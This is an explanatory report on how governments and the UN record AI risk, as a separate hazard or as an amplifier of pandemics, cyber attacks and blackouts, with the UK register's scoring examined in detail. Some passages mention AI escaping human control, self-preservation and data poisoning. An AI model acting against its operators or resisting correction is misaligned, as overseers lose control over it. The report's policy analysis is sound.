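# Whether AI risk is a separate hazard or an amplifier of other catastrophes

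## What a risk register does and where AI could enter it

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways, and people who rank catastrophic risks disagree about how to record it. Some list AI as a separate hazard, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others count only what AI adds to hazards already on the list, for example by making a disease easier to engineer or reducing the skill needed for a cyber attack. The choice affects which scenario officials write down, how high they rank it and who has to prepare for it.

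### Likelihood and impact

A risk register is a list of possible emergencies that scores each one for likelihood and impact. Governments use one to compare very different dangers on the same scales and decide what to prepare for. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment, and its main readers are people who plan for emergencies in businesses and voluntary organisations. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

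British officials base each entry on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk with highly unlikely extremes left out. They estimate how probable the scenario is within a fixed period and how much harm it would do, then plot the two scores on a grid. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new entry in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and releases destructive malware. Officials put its likelihood at 5–25% and its impact at "moderate", which allows for up to 200 deaths.

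Ranking two risks is easy when one is at least as likely and at least as harmful as the other. A pandemic and a national power failure both carry the top British impact score, and the pandemic ranks higher because officials think it is more likely. When one risk is more likely and the other more harmful, the grid alone doesn't determine which ranks higher. A common solution is to multiply likelihood by impact. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths both equal 100 expected deaths. Officials must still judge whether the two risks deserve the same effort, since a country may recover far more easily from the smaller disaster.

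The trigger is only part of what makes a disaster likely or harmful. In the official United Nations terminology, set out in UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), disaster risk is a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. (UNDRR is the UN office for disaster risk reduction.) A UN briefing paper by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, gives the definitions:

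- A hazard is a process, event or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption.
- Exposure is the people, buildings and other assets that lie in the hazard's reach.
- Vulnerability is the set of conditions that make them easier to harm.

In a flood, the rising river is the hazard, the houses on the plain are the exposure, and a resident who cannot climb stairs is more vulnerable than a neighbour who can. Capacity is whatever helps people cope, such as warnings and rescue boats. UNDRR gives no formula for combining the four, but under its definition a government can lower a risk without changing the hazard, by moving the houses or improving the warnings. AI can change any of the four. AI that finds security flaws can strengthen an attack, and a hospital that hands its scheduling to AI exposes its patients to AI failures. AI that spots an outbreak early adds capacity.

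### Global catastrophic and existential risk

National registers mostly cover emergencies that the country would survive. Much of the argument about AI concerns larger losses, for which researchers use two terms.

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of serious harm to civilisation worldwide. Stauffer and colleagues set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or a change in humanity's future course, with recovery still possible. They admit that the 10% figure is arbitrary. Other researchers have proposed at least 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Stauffer and colleagues put deaths from COVID-19 at 6–20 million, around 0.1% of humanity, so even the lower threshold is about a hundred times higher. In the British register, "catastrophic" has a much weaker meaning, the top band of a national scale.

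Stauffer and colleagues define existential risk as the risk of human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes, also includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), similarly includes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The difference matters for AI because it affects whether a permanent worldwide dictatorship counts as existential, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists such a dictatorship as something AI could bring about. It would count under Bostrom's definition, but it is hard to call it a collapse of society when billions of people might still be alive and the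 electricity running.

Kasirzadeh also points out that writers use "risk" in more than one sense, one of which is the cause of an unwanted event. Most register entries name an event, such as a pandemic, a flood or a power failure. Because "AI" names a technology, anyone who wants to give it an entry has to specify what event would occur.

### Misuse, failure and loss of control

AI enters a catastrophe in three main ways.

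People may misuse AI to do harm. It can supply knowledge or labour that a criminal or hostile state lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in cyber operations. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

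AI may also fail by accident in a system that depends on it. For example, a bank or a grid operator relies on AI for a decision, the AI gets it wrong, and no one steps in soon enough. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make such failures more dangerous because people have less chance to intervene.

AI could also escape human control, meaning that AI systems would act against their operators' wishes in ways that people cannot stop or correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this. A year later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs of a warning that AI could advance beyond human control, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested that he was worried about human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he's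 worried about risk of human extinction*).

Other authors categorize AI risks differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) surveys several schemes and calls the choice of categories "fairly subjective". One of these schemes separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A report for the World Internet Conference by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, uses five areas. It separates risks to critical systems from catastrophic and existential risks, which it links mainly to loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The three ways above leave out structural risks, such as competition that pushes developers to release systems too early. It seems fair to treat such pressures as making misuse, failure or loss of control more likely, though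 some authors would give them more weight.

### Two classifications and one power cut

A register treats AI as a separate hazard if AI has its own entry, with its own scenario, likelihood and impact. It treats AI as an amplifier if AI appears only as a higher likelihood or greater impact in the entries for other hazards. An amplifier measured by how much total risk would fall without it is called a risk factor. A government can use both methods as long as it does not count the same event twice. Britain already uses both. According to a ministerial answer of February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, AI is among the national register's long-term "chronic" risks, and loss of control is in a separate AI risk register.

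In a hypothetical case, a small hostile group has money but no engineers who understand electricity networks. It uses an AI agent to find a flaw in the grid operator's software, write the malicious code and choose when to attack. On a January evening the national grid goes down, and telephones, water pumps and fuel stations soon follow. The consequences are close to those in an earlier British risk register. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry for electricity infrastructure assumes a total failure of the transmission network in winter, with up to seven days to restore supply and possibly months for some critical services. In December 2025, according to NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, attackers tried to disrupt Poland's energy systems by targeting distributed energy resources, the smaller installations spread across a network.

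Suppose officials put the chance of a successful attack on the grid within two years at 1.5% without AI and 4.5% with it. They could write either of these entries:

| | Under "cyber attack" | Under "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Attackers bring down the grid; AI is one of their tools | AI does expert work for attackers; the grid is one of several targets |
| Likelihood | 4.5% | The 3 points that AI adds for the grid, plus whatever it adds for other targets |
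| Who prepares | Energy ministry, grid operator | Technology ministry, AI developers |
| Prevention | Isolated control systems, quicker software repairs | Tests before a model's release, monitoring for misuse |

The two registers soon produce different scores. One of the British likelihood bands runs from 1% to 5%, so the cyber entry would keep the score it had before AI tripled the danger. Now suppose that AI also adds 3 points to the chance of an attack on the water supply, and 3 points to the chance of one on telecommunications. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one that would not have happened without AI is just under 9%, which puts the AI entry in the next band up. Both registers describe the same world, but AI's contribution leaves the score for "cyber attack" unchanged and becomes a prominent risk when listed under "AI". That AI entry is made up of attacks that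 the people responsible for electricity, water and telephones may already be planning for.

The boundary of the AI entry is also awkward. The 3 points cover attacks that would not have happened without AI. But a group that was going to attack anyway may also use AI, and someone has to decide whether to count its attack under the AI entry.

The heading a scenario is listed under matters most for prevention and less for the emergency response. When the power is off, people need fuel, working communications and humanitarian help whatever the heading, and the UK government says it prepares for consequences that many risks share, regardless of their cause.

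It also matters which of the three ways applies. If the grid operator's own AI misjudges demand and shuts down power stations, the event belongs under "power failure" because nobody attacked the grid. If an AI agent takes down the grid against the wishes of everyone who runs the agent, "cyber attack" describes the damage well enough, but the usual methods of deterring and catching human attackers would help little.

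### The wording of the 2023 extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, announced its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority and classes that risk with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories listed in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and scientists who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

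"From AI" makes AI the source of the extinction, and "other" puts it in the same list as pandemics and nuclear war, so the wording describes AI as a separate hazard. Someone who thought of AI as an amplifier would have asked governments to reduce the risk of extinction from pandemics and nuclear war, which AI makes worse.

The sentence does not explain how AI would kill everyone, and it may do so through other hazards on the list. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how a team of three tried to work out whether AI could cause human extinction by exploiting nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Extinction seemed very hard to achieve but possible, through engineered pathogens or the mass production of extremely potent greenhouse gases. If an AI released such a pathogen, the deaths would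 fit equally well under "AI" and "pandemics".

The Center for AI Safety wanted a succinct statement that would make severe risks easier to talk about, and hundreds of people had to be willing to sign it, so its wording shouldn't be read as a considered taxonomy either. Hinton, Bengio and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, which warns that AI could "escalate risks such as engineered pandemics". That phrase treats AI as an amplifier, although the same text also warns that human control will become harder to keep.

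Researchers also differ. The philosopher Toby Ord lists AI that does not share human aims as a separate existential risk, alongside nuclear weapons and biological dangers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by contrast, stresses that many existential risks could come from AI amplifying existing concerns, and the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk" but changes the speed, scale and interaction of old ones. Stauffer and colleagues treat AI as both a magnifier of armed conflict and pandemics and an existential risk "in and of itself". Both descriptions can be true, so facts about AI will not be enough to settle how a government should record it. Because a register exists to help people prepare, the test has to be which entry, or pair of entries, leads to better decisions.

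## How hazards trigger, amplify and compound one another

Scoring hazards separately works best when they are independent, and often they are not. In 2013, wildfires in Uganda's Rwenzori Mountains destroyed vegetation that had slowed rainwater running downhill. When heavy rain came, the swollen rivers set off landslides that filled the water with debris, and the resulting flash flood destroyed buildings and a bridge. A wildfire score based only on the burnt land would leave out the flood damage.

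UNDRR and the International Science Council's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) added a section to each profile on how the hazard interacts with others. The profiles are standard scientific descriptions of hazards, from avalanches to financial shocks. The World Health Organization uses them in its reference systems, and UNDRR uses their hazard names in its disaster-loss databases.

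### Three relations

UNDRR and the International Science Council distinguish three relations:

- Triggering: one hazard event causes another. A tropical storm floods the sewers, and the flooding sets off an outbreak of cholera.
- Amplification: one hazard changes the likelihood or size of a later one. Drought makes wildfires more likely.
- Compounding: two or more hazards strike the same place or period, and their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. An earthquake during extreme cold is an example.

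These terms come from research on natural hazards. The UN text cites a 2020 typology of weather and climate events by Jakob Zscheischler and colleagues for compounding, and a 2014 review by Joel Gill and Bruce Malamud for the opposite of amplification, in which one hazard makes another less likely. Research on infrastructure adds the cascade, a chain in which one failure sets off the next. *Power Outage/ or Blackout*, UNDRR's profile of power cuts, draws on a 2016 paper by Gianluca Pescaroli and David Alexander and traces cascades to a mixture of physical, social and organisational causes.

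The UN definitions contain no formulas, but conditional probability makes the differences clearer. P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. In both triggering and amplification, P(B | A) is higher than the probability of B without A. A trigger sets off B itself, while with an amplifier something else still has to set off B, and the amplifier makes that easier.

Take a made-up example in which a lightning strike has a 2% chance of starting a wildfire in a wet summer and a 10% chance in a drought. Lightning is the trigger and drought is the amplifier:

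P(fire | lightning, drought) > P(fire | lightning, no drought)

If 20 strikes hit the forest in a summer, the chance of at least one fire is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, in the wet year and 1 − 0.90²⁰, or 88%, in the dry one. Without lightning or another spark, there is no fire in either year. An amplifier may also make a fire bigger without changing the chance that it starts.

Compounding mainly concerns the harm hazards do together. Suppose a town has a 2% chance of an earthquake each year, and extreme cold covers 5% of its days. If the two are independent, the chance of an earthquake in extreme cold is 2% × 5%, or 0.1% a year. Suppose also that the earthquake alone would kill 100 people and the cold alone 50, but the two together would kill 400 because survivors would have lost their homes. The combination then causes 250 extra deaths, even though neither hazard made the other more likely. A register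 with separate entries for earthquakes and cold has no obvious place to count these deaths.

Assuming independence is reasonable for earthquakes and cold weather but not for deliberate attacks, since an attacker can wait for a cold spell before attacking the grid. An attack may then be much more likely in cold weather than on average, so the two would coincide more often than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests. Terms designed for storms and earthquakes therefore need some care when applied to hazards that involve human planning.

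A high conditional probability also does not prove that one hazard affects another. The science magazine Eos reported that power cuts in the United States were even more likely when two kinds of severe weather, most often heat and rain, struck at once than when only one did. UNDRR warns in the blackout profile that events that occur together do not necessarily cause or amplify each other. They may share a cause. To show that A amplifies B, researchers have to estimate how likely or severe B would have been without A. Likewise, if cyber attacks and AI use rose in the same years, that would not be enough to show that AI caused the increase in attacks.

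### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity. It was the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate.

Excessive voltage caused the failure. Grid operators have to keep voltage within a set range, and if it rises too far above that range, power plants disconnect automatically to protect their equipment. Many plants also help hold voltage down by absorbing "reactive power", energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When one of these plants disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises for everything still connected.

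The sequence below combines ENTSO-E's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation disturb the grid. Operators cut exports and reconnect power lines | The oscillations fade, but the lines carry less power, which raises voltage |
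| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts (MW) | They absorb less reactive power, and voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it | Voltage rises further |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW | Voltage rises further |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the European grid |
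| 12:33:19–12:33:21 | Emergency systems cut off some customers. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | The collapse continues |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | Total blackout |

From 12:32:57 this was mostly a chain of triggers, in which each disconnection raised the voltage and the higher voltage caused the next disconnection. The emergency systems worked as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and not for a rapid rise in voltage.

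Several existing conditions made the chain of disconnections more likely to end in a blackout. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so they could disconnect at or just above the highest permitted voltage. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protection too low. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the voltage on the 400 kV side of the Granada transformer was only 417.9 kV when it disconnected.

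Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and voltage rose. Shunt reactors also absorb reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand. Minutes earlier, operators had disconnected some of the reactors when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

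These conditions acted like the drought in the wildfire example. On most days they caused no blackout, but on 28 April they let a local disturbance spread. The panel found no single root cause, and ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called the event a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026). Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that the accumulated circumstances went far beyond the "N-1" criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one component. Red Eléctrica had an interest in showing that it had met the required standard, but it was right that the standard has a limit. A grid can pass a test of one failure at a time and still collapse when several weaknesses combine, and a register that examines one hazard at a time can miss the same kind of combination.

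The panel also ran simulations to see what would have changed the outcome. According to Power Magazine, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The simulations are much better evidence than a list of everything that was wrong that day, because they separate a weakness that mattered from one that may only have looked important.

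Trains, traffic signals and telecommunications then failed across much of the peninsula. Voice communications also broke down at local network companies and power plants, which slowed efforts to restore power. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid without outside power failed, so engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Spain's transmission network was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day.

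The day was mild and sunny, which probably saved lives. UNDRR notes that a heat wave or cold wave can worsen the effects of a power cut on hospitals, communications and water supplies. It also warns that people who burn fuel indoors risk carbon monoxide poisoning. The profile describes the weather as "amplifying" these effects, though under the UN's own definitions a power cut during a cold wave is a compound event. The categories overlap in practice, and a single disaster can involve triggering, amplifying and compounding.

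A Spanish government investigation ruled out a cyber attack, according to Enlit World, and AI is not among the main causes the panel identified. AI could still trigger a similar cascade if a faulty AI controller disconnected a large plant. It could also amplify one if it had chosen unsuitable protection settings for hundreds of plants, an error that might go unnoticed for years. AI could reduce the danger by switching on reactors faster than people can, though automating them, as the panel recommends, doesn't require AI.

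### The UN's 2023 study of hazards that escalate

A cascade across two countries is still far smaller than a global catastrophe. To find out which hazards could grow that large, Stauffer and colleagues reviewed research on catastrophic risk, held two expert consultations and surveyed specialists linked to UNDRR. The survey covered the 302 hazards then in the Hazard Information Profiles, and the analysis used 254 responses.

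Ten hazards came out with the highest agreement that they could escalate:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear agents and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, and hazards from the Internet of Things (everyday devices and machines connected to the internet)
- international armed conflict, and environmental degradation from conflict.

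Agreement was the share of people rating a hazard who thought it could escalate. All 26 respondents who rated international armed conflict thought it could, so agreement was 100%. For flash floods, 38 of 77 thought so, which made agreement only 49% even though more people had said yes.

The researchers dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses, which is a very low threshold. A hazard with five votes in favour and none against would score 100%, the same as armed conflict and higher than a hazard with 38 in favour and two against. Even if the respondents had been a random sample of experts, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 100% for five out of five, and from about 87% to 100% for 26 out of 26. So five respondents could all agree even if experts as a whole were as divided as those who rated flash floods.

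Agreement that a hazard can escalate is also weak evidence of how likely it is to do so, or how far. Algal blooms are on the study's list because they can poison seafood, kill fish and damage food supplies. These harms are serious, but it is hard to see how they would kill a tenth of humanity, the study's threshold for a global catastrophe. Nuclear winter, on the same list, could starve up to five billion people by one estimate the study cites. The list is useful as a set of candidates but much less useful as a ranking, which the researchers did not intend it to be.

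Respondents also named two drivers of risk that were missing from the profiles: climate change, and AI and its capabilities. Stauffer and colleagues suggested that the profiles left both out because such drivers cover many hazards or are still emerging. An AI-related hazard might be biological, if someone used AI to engineer a pathogen, or social, if AI caused an economic crash.

The survey did not include AI among its 302 hazards, so AI has no agreement score to compare with those of war or pandemics. The study's conclusion that AI is both an amplifier and an existential risk in itself therefore rests on the literature and experts' comments rather than on agreement scores. The study argues in more detail for amplification, which it says could happen through autonomous weapons, engineered pathogens and missed signs of an outbreak. Its case for AI as a separate danger is mainly about future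 systems that might improve themselves, try to preserve themselves and pursue goals that people do not understand.

### AI and the 2025 list

Stauffer and colleagues proposed that the next edition of the profiles consider the two missing drivers. UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) announced a revised list of 281 hazards in eight types. The full list, in PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), has seven cyber hazards, including malware, phishing and attacks through suppliers, but no entry for AI. The Internet of Things, one of the ten hazards from the 2023 study, lost its separate entry when the cyber group was reorganised.

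The rules for the original list help explain why AI is absent. A hazard had to have the potential to affect a community, have a measurable place and time, and allow people to act before and after it struck. AI as a general technology fits both categories that the experts left out: underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change, and complex human activities that they could not tie to a limited set of hazards.

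A second difficulty is that the diagrams in the profiles leave out amplifiers, which appear only in the accompanying text, and only where information is available. Each diagram puts a hazard in the middle, with the hazards that can trigger it above and those it can trigger below. UNDRR and the International Science Council chose this design to keep the profiles simple. They acknowledge that it leaves out a great deal, and recommend more work on amplification and compounding. Others also map the links between risks, including Britain.

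The diagrams would omit AI even where it directly triggered another hazard, because every box holds the number of a listed hazard and AI has no number. Giving AI a number would solve only part of the problem. If AI mainly makes attacks easier for people who already want to carry them out, that is amplification, which would still belong in the text. A planner who looked only at the diagram for power cuts would not learn that AI had made them more likely. Loss records based on the list would also miss AI's role, since a blackout caused with AI's help would be listed only as a blackout.

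The text of the blackout profile mentions a form of AI as a protection. UNDRR describes a deep-learning system that predicted blackouts with 98.71% accuracy on a test dataset. That result is encouraging for predicting failures that resemble past ones, but it is weaker evidence that the system could predict an event like the Iberian blackout, which ENTSO-E called the first of its kind.

An amplifier can still have its own entry. Drought has one and also amplifies wildfires. Antimicrobial resistance, which is also on the list, is a closer precedent because its main danger is that it makes infections harder to treat.

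The 2025 revision also offers a precedent for the other side. The earlier list had four entries for tsunamis, divided by cause, and the experts merged them into one because a tsunami has the same characteristics and impacts whatever triggers it. By that reasoning, a power cut is the same hazard whether or not AI helped to cause it. But the list has exceptions, such as "Environmental degradation from conflict", which has its own entry although its name includes the cause.

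Existing "chapeau" profiles, which give general information about a family of hazards, offer a compromise. The one for toxic gases covers gases that have no profile of their own, while ammonia and chlorine keep separate entries. A similar profile for AI could explain how it contributes to several kinds of disaster while leaving pandemics and blackouts in their present categories. Loss of control would fit less easily, because the profile would first have to describe an event with a measurable place and time.

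## How the United Kingdom's risk register records AI

British officials cover AI in three documents. The National Risk Register scores sudden emergencies and includes AI as something that makes them worse. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* has an entry for AI but does not score it. Scenarios in which people lose control of AI are in an AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

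### How officials score a risk

Officials place the risks in the 2026 edition on a grid with five bands in each direction:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines the likelihood score as the chance that a risk occurs at least once in a set period. The UK government uses five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats change faster.

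The choice of period can move a risk into a different band. An event with a steady 2% chance each year has a 4% chance over two years and a 9.6% chance over five, so it would score 3 as a malicious risk and 4 as a non-malicious one. It isn't obvious which period would suit loss of control. There may be no human attacker, which points to five years, but AI changes quickly, and rapid change is the government's reason for using two.

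The register scores impact on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The overall score now depends mainly on the most severe consequences. Officials used to average the dimensions, a method that Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, criticised in evidence to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee for its report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). A disaster that scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for each of the other six dimensions would have averaged only 1.6.

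### Extinction and the top impact band

Telecoms Tech News reported that a "significant" impact in the 2023 edition meant up to 1,000 deaths and costs in the billions of pounds. The "catastrophic" band therefore starts just above 1,000 deaths, and it has no upper limit. The "moderate" band stops at 200 deaths, so the largest death toll in the "significant" band is about five times the smallest. In the "catastrophic" band, the largest possible toll is the whole British population of about 69 million, which is about 69,000 times the smallest.

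Three invented scenarios show what this does to a ranking:

| Scenario | Deaths in Britain | Likelihood | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical explosion | 2,000 | 3% | 3 | 5 | 60 |
| Severe epidemic | 400,000 | 3% | 3 | 5 | 12,000 |
| Human extinction | 69 million | 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 69,000 |

The explosion and the epidemic fall in the same square of the grid, although one kills 200 times as many people as the other. Extinction has an expected death toll more than a thousand times that of the explosion, even counting only deaths in the UK, but the grid makes it look like the least urgent of the three. The lowest likelihood band also has no lower limit, so a risk with a one in a thousand chance gets the same score as one with a one in a billion chance.

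An extinction scenario might never appear on the register's grid, because a reasonable worst case excludes highly unlikely extremes. Officials could instead score a milder version of the same danger.

The missing upper limit matters little to people who plan emergency responses. A hospital can't prepare for the death of everyone in the country, and an emergency with 5,000 deaths would already need all its resources. The limit matters more for prevention, where a government has to decide how much effort to put into avoiding a very unlikely but enormous loss. Dr Piers Millett, one of the committee's witnesses, warned that it is easy to focus too much on likelihood and forget that some rare events are too harmful to set aside.

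### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords appointed the committee in October 2020. It heard 85 witnesses, took evidence on subjects including AI, and read the classified assessment behind the public register. It concluded that the government's method failed to account for chronic risks and for interconnected or cascading risks, and was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks. AI could plausibly belong to all three groups.

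COVID-19 was the committee's main example. Officials had ranked a pandemic among the highest-priority risks, but they expected influenza and suggested that a coronavirus could cause up to 100 deaths. The peer who opened a Lords debate on the report put the actual number at some 211,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2023). An AI entry with a single scenario could likewise identify the risk but get the scenario wrong. The committee recommended several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms.

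At the time, officials looked two years ahead when assessing every risk. Roger Hargreaves ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment. He defended the short period on the grounds that uncertainty grows over longer ones. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute added that a risk can quickly go from unlikely to likely, and suggested that officials assess this "velocity" too. The committee asked officials to look five years ahead, review fast-changing risks more often, and look 15 years ahead for chronic and low-likelihood risks.

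The committee also doubted the likelihood scores. Estimates for some risks, especially malicious ones, were uncertain by a factor of ten or more. If officials can only estimate the chance of an attack as between 0.6% and 6%, the attack could belong in any of three bands. The committee thought the grid could give "a false sense of confidence". This criticism applies especially to AI, because past frequencies are a poor guide to its risks.

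In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the government agreed with the "spirit" of the report and accepted many of its recommendations. It was already reviewing its method with help from the Royal Academy of Engineering. It also promised a project on how long-term trends, including the use of digital technology, could affect existing risks or create new ones.

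The government has now made some of the changes the committee wanted. It assesses non-malicious risks over five years and chronic risks separately. It still assesses malicious risks over two years, including cyber attacks, its own example of a danger that AI makes worse.

### Why AI counts as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the register in 2023. According to Tech Monitor, that edition described AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute". The government nevertheless treated AI as a chronic risk, and it kept chronic risks off the scored list. The Cabinet Office said it did this because emergency planners would find the register easier to use without them and because chronic risks needed a separate process.

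The United Kingdom defines an acute risk as a discrete event that needs a sudden emergency response, and a chronic risk as one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Lost jobs, more convincing fraud and a steady increase in disinformation fit the chronic definition well, while an AI system that suddenly disables a payment network fits the acute one.

The separate process produced the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It covers 26 risks in seven themes, and "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" is one of four published entries under technology and cyber security. Officials argue that probabilities work less well for systemic dangers that last for years. For each risk, they reviewed the evidence, used existing scenarios or workshops to explore how the risk might develop, and mapped its links with other risks.

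The analysis includes instructions for organisations that want to try the method. A group picks several chronic risks, writes short stories in which they combine, and follows the consequences, sometimes for 20 years or more. In one example, which combines AI, cyber threats and skills shortages, AI-designed ransomware makes attacks more frequent and severe. Firms try to hire more defenders, but too few qualified people are available, so many firms remain exposed.

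This method can lead to useful ideas that estimating a probability would not. In the ransomware story, training more defenders would help even if nobody could restrain the AI. But the story doesn't help a minister choose between spending on AI and spending on antimicrobial resistance, which is also among the 26.

The government chose not to score chronic risks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published older guidance for the classified assessment, in which officials were told to write a chronic risk, such as modern slavery, as an increase or decrease over a set period. An equivalent scenario for AI might be that AI doubles the number of successful cyber attacks on hospitals within five years. Officials could then estimate the likelihood and harm of that increase. The figures would be rough, and officials would have to justify choosing a doubling rather than a tripling, but AI would be on the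 same scale as other dangers.

### What the AI entry contains

The entry focuses on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can do many kinds of tasks. The harms it lists are biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses and "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data that an AI system learns from. Officials expect that easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, could help less sophisticated attackers in the short term. They think an arms race could later make international agreement on misuse harder.

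A diagram links AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of large technology companies and harm to vulnerable people. The other two are acute:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack, because frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons".
- Cyber attack, because AI could help people carry out more sophisticated attacks.

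Both acute links describe how misuse of AI could amplify other risks. Neither covers an AI system that fails by accident or escapes control, and the entry doesn't name loss of control, although it does mention that AI could advance faster than safety measures. Officials present the links as examples, so the lack of a link to power failure doesn't show that they see no connection. The entry also doesn't estimate the size of either effect. It notes that AI could make a biological attack easier, for example, but not how much officials think this would increase the danger.

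### AI in the scored entries

According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, government departments and other public bodies own and score the risks in the register. Whenever they update the assessment, they must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, appear in acute events and make them worse. This rule formally connects the two documents and gives the work to people who understand the hazard. For example, people who know how a water company's control systems operate are well placed to judge what an attacker could do with AI.

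The rule's effect is easiest to see in cyber attacks. In its guide to the 2026 edition, the UK government explains that AI can automate attacks, make them faster and more efficient, and reduce the skill an attacker needs. Defence Online reported that Darren Jones, the minister who presented the edition to Parliament in July, also said that AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks. By contrast, the guide's short descriptions of pandemics and power failures do not mention AI.

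Several of the new entries concern digital systems. In one, attackers break into data centres shared by many companies, steal data and disrupt services. The services take days or weeks to recover, and restoring the lost data could take years. Infosecurity Magazine reports the same scores as for the attack on a water company, a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact. It adds that a moderate impact can include up to 400 casualties, in addition to the deaths, and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. An attack on police systems has the same scores. Another entry covers disruption to data infrastructure without a cyber attack.

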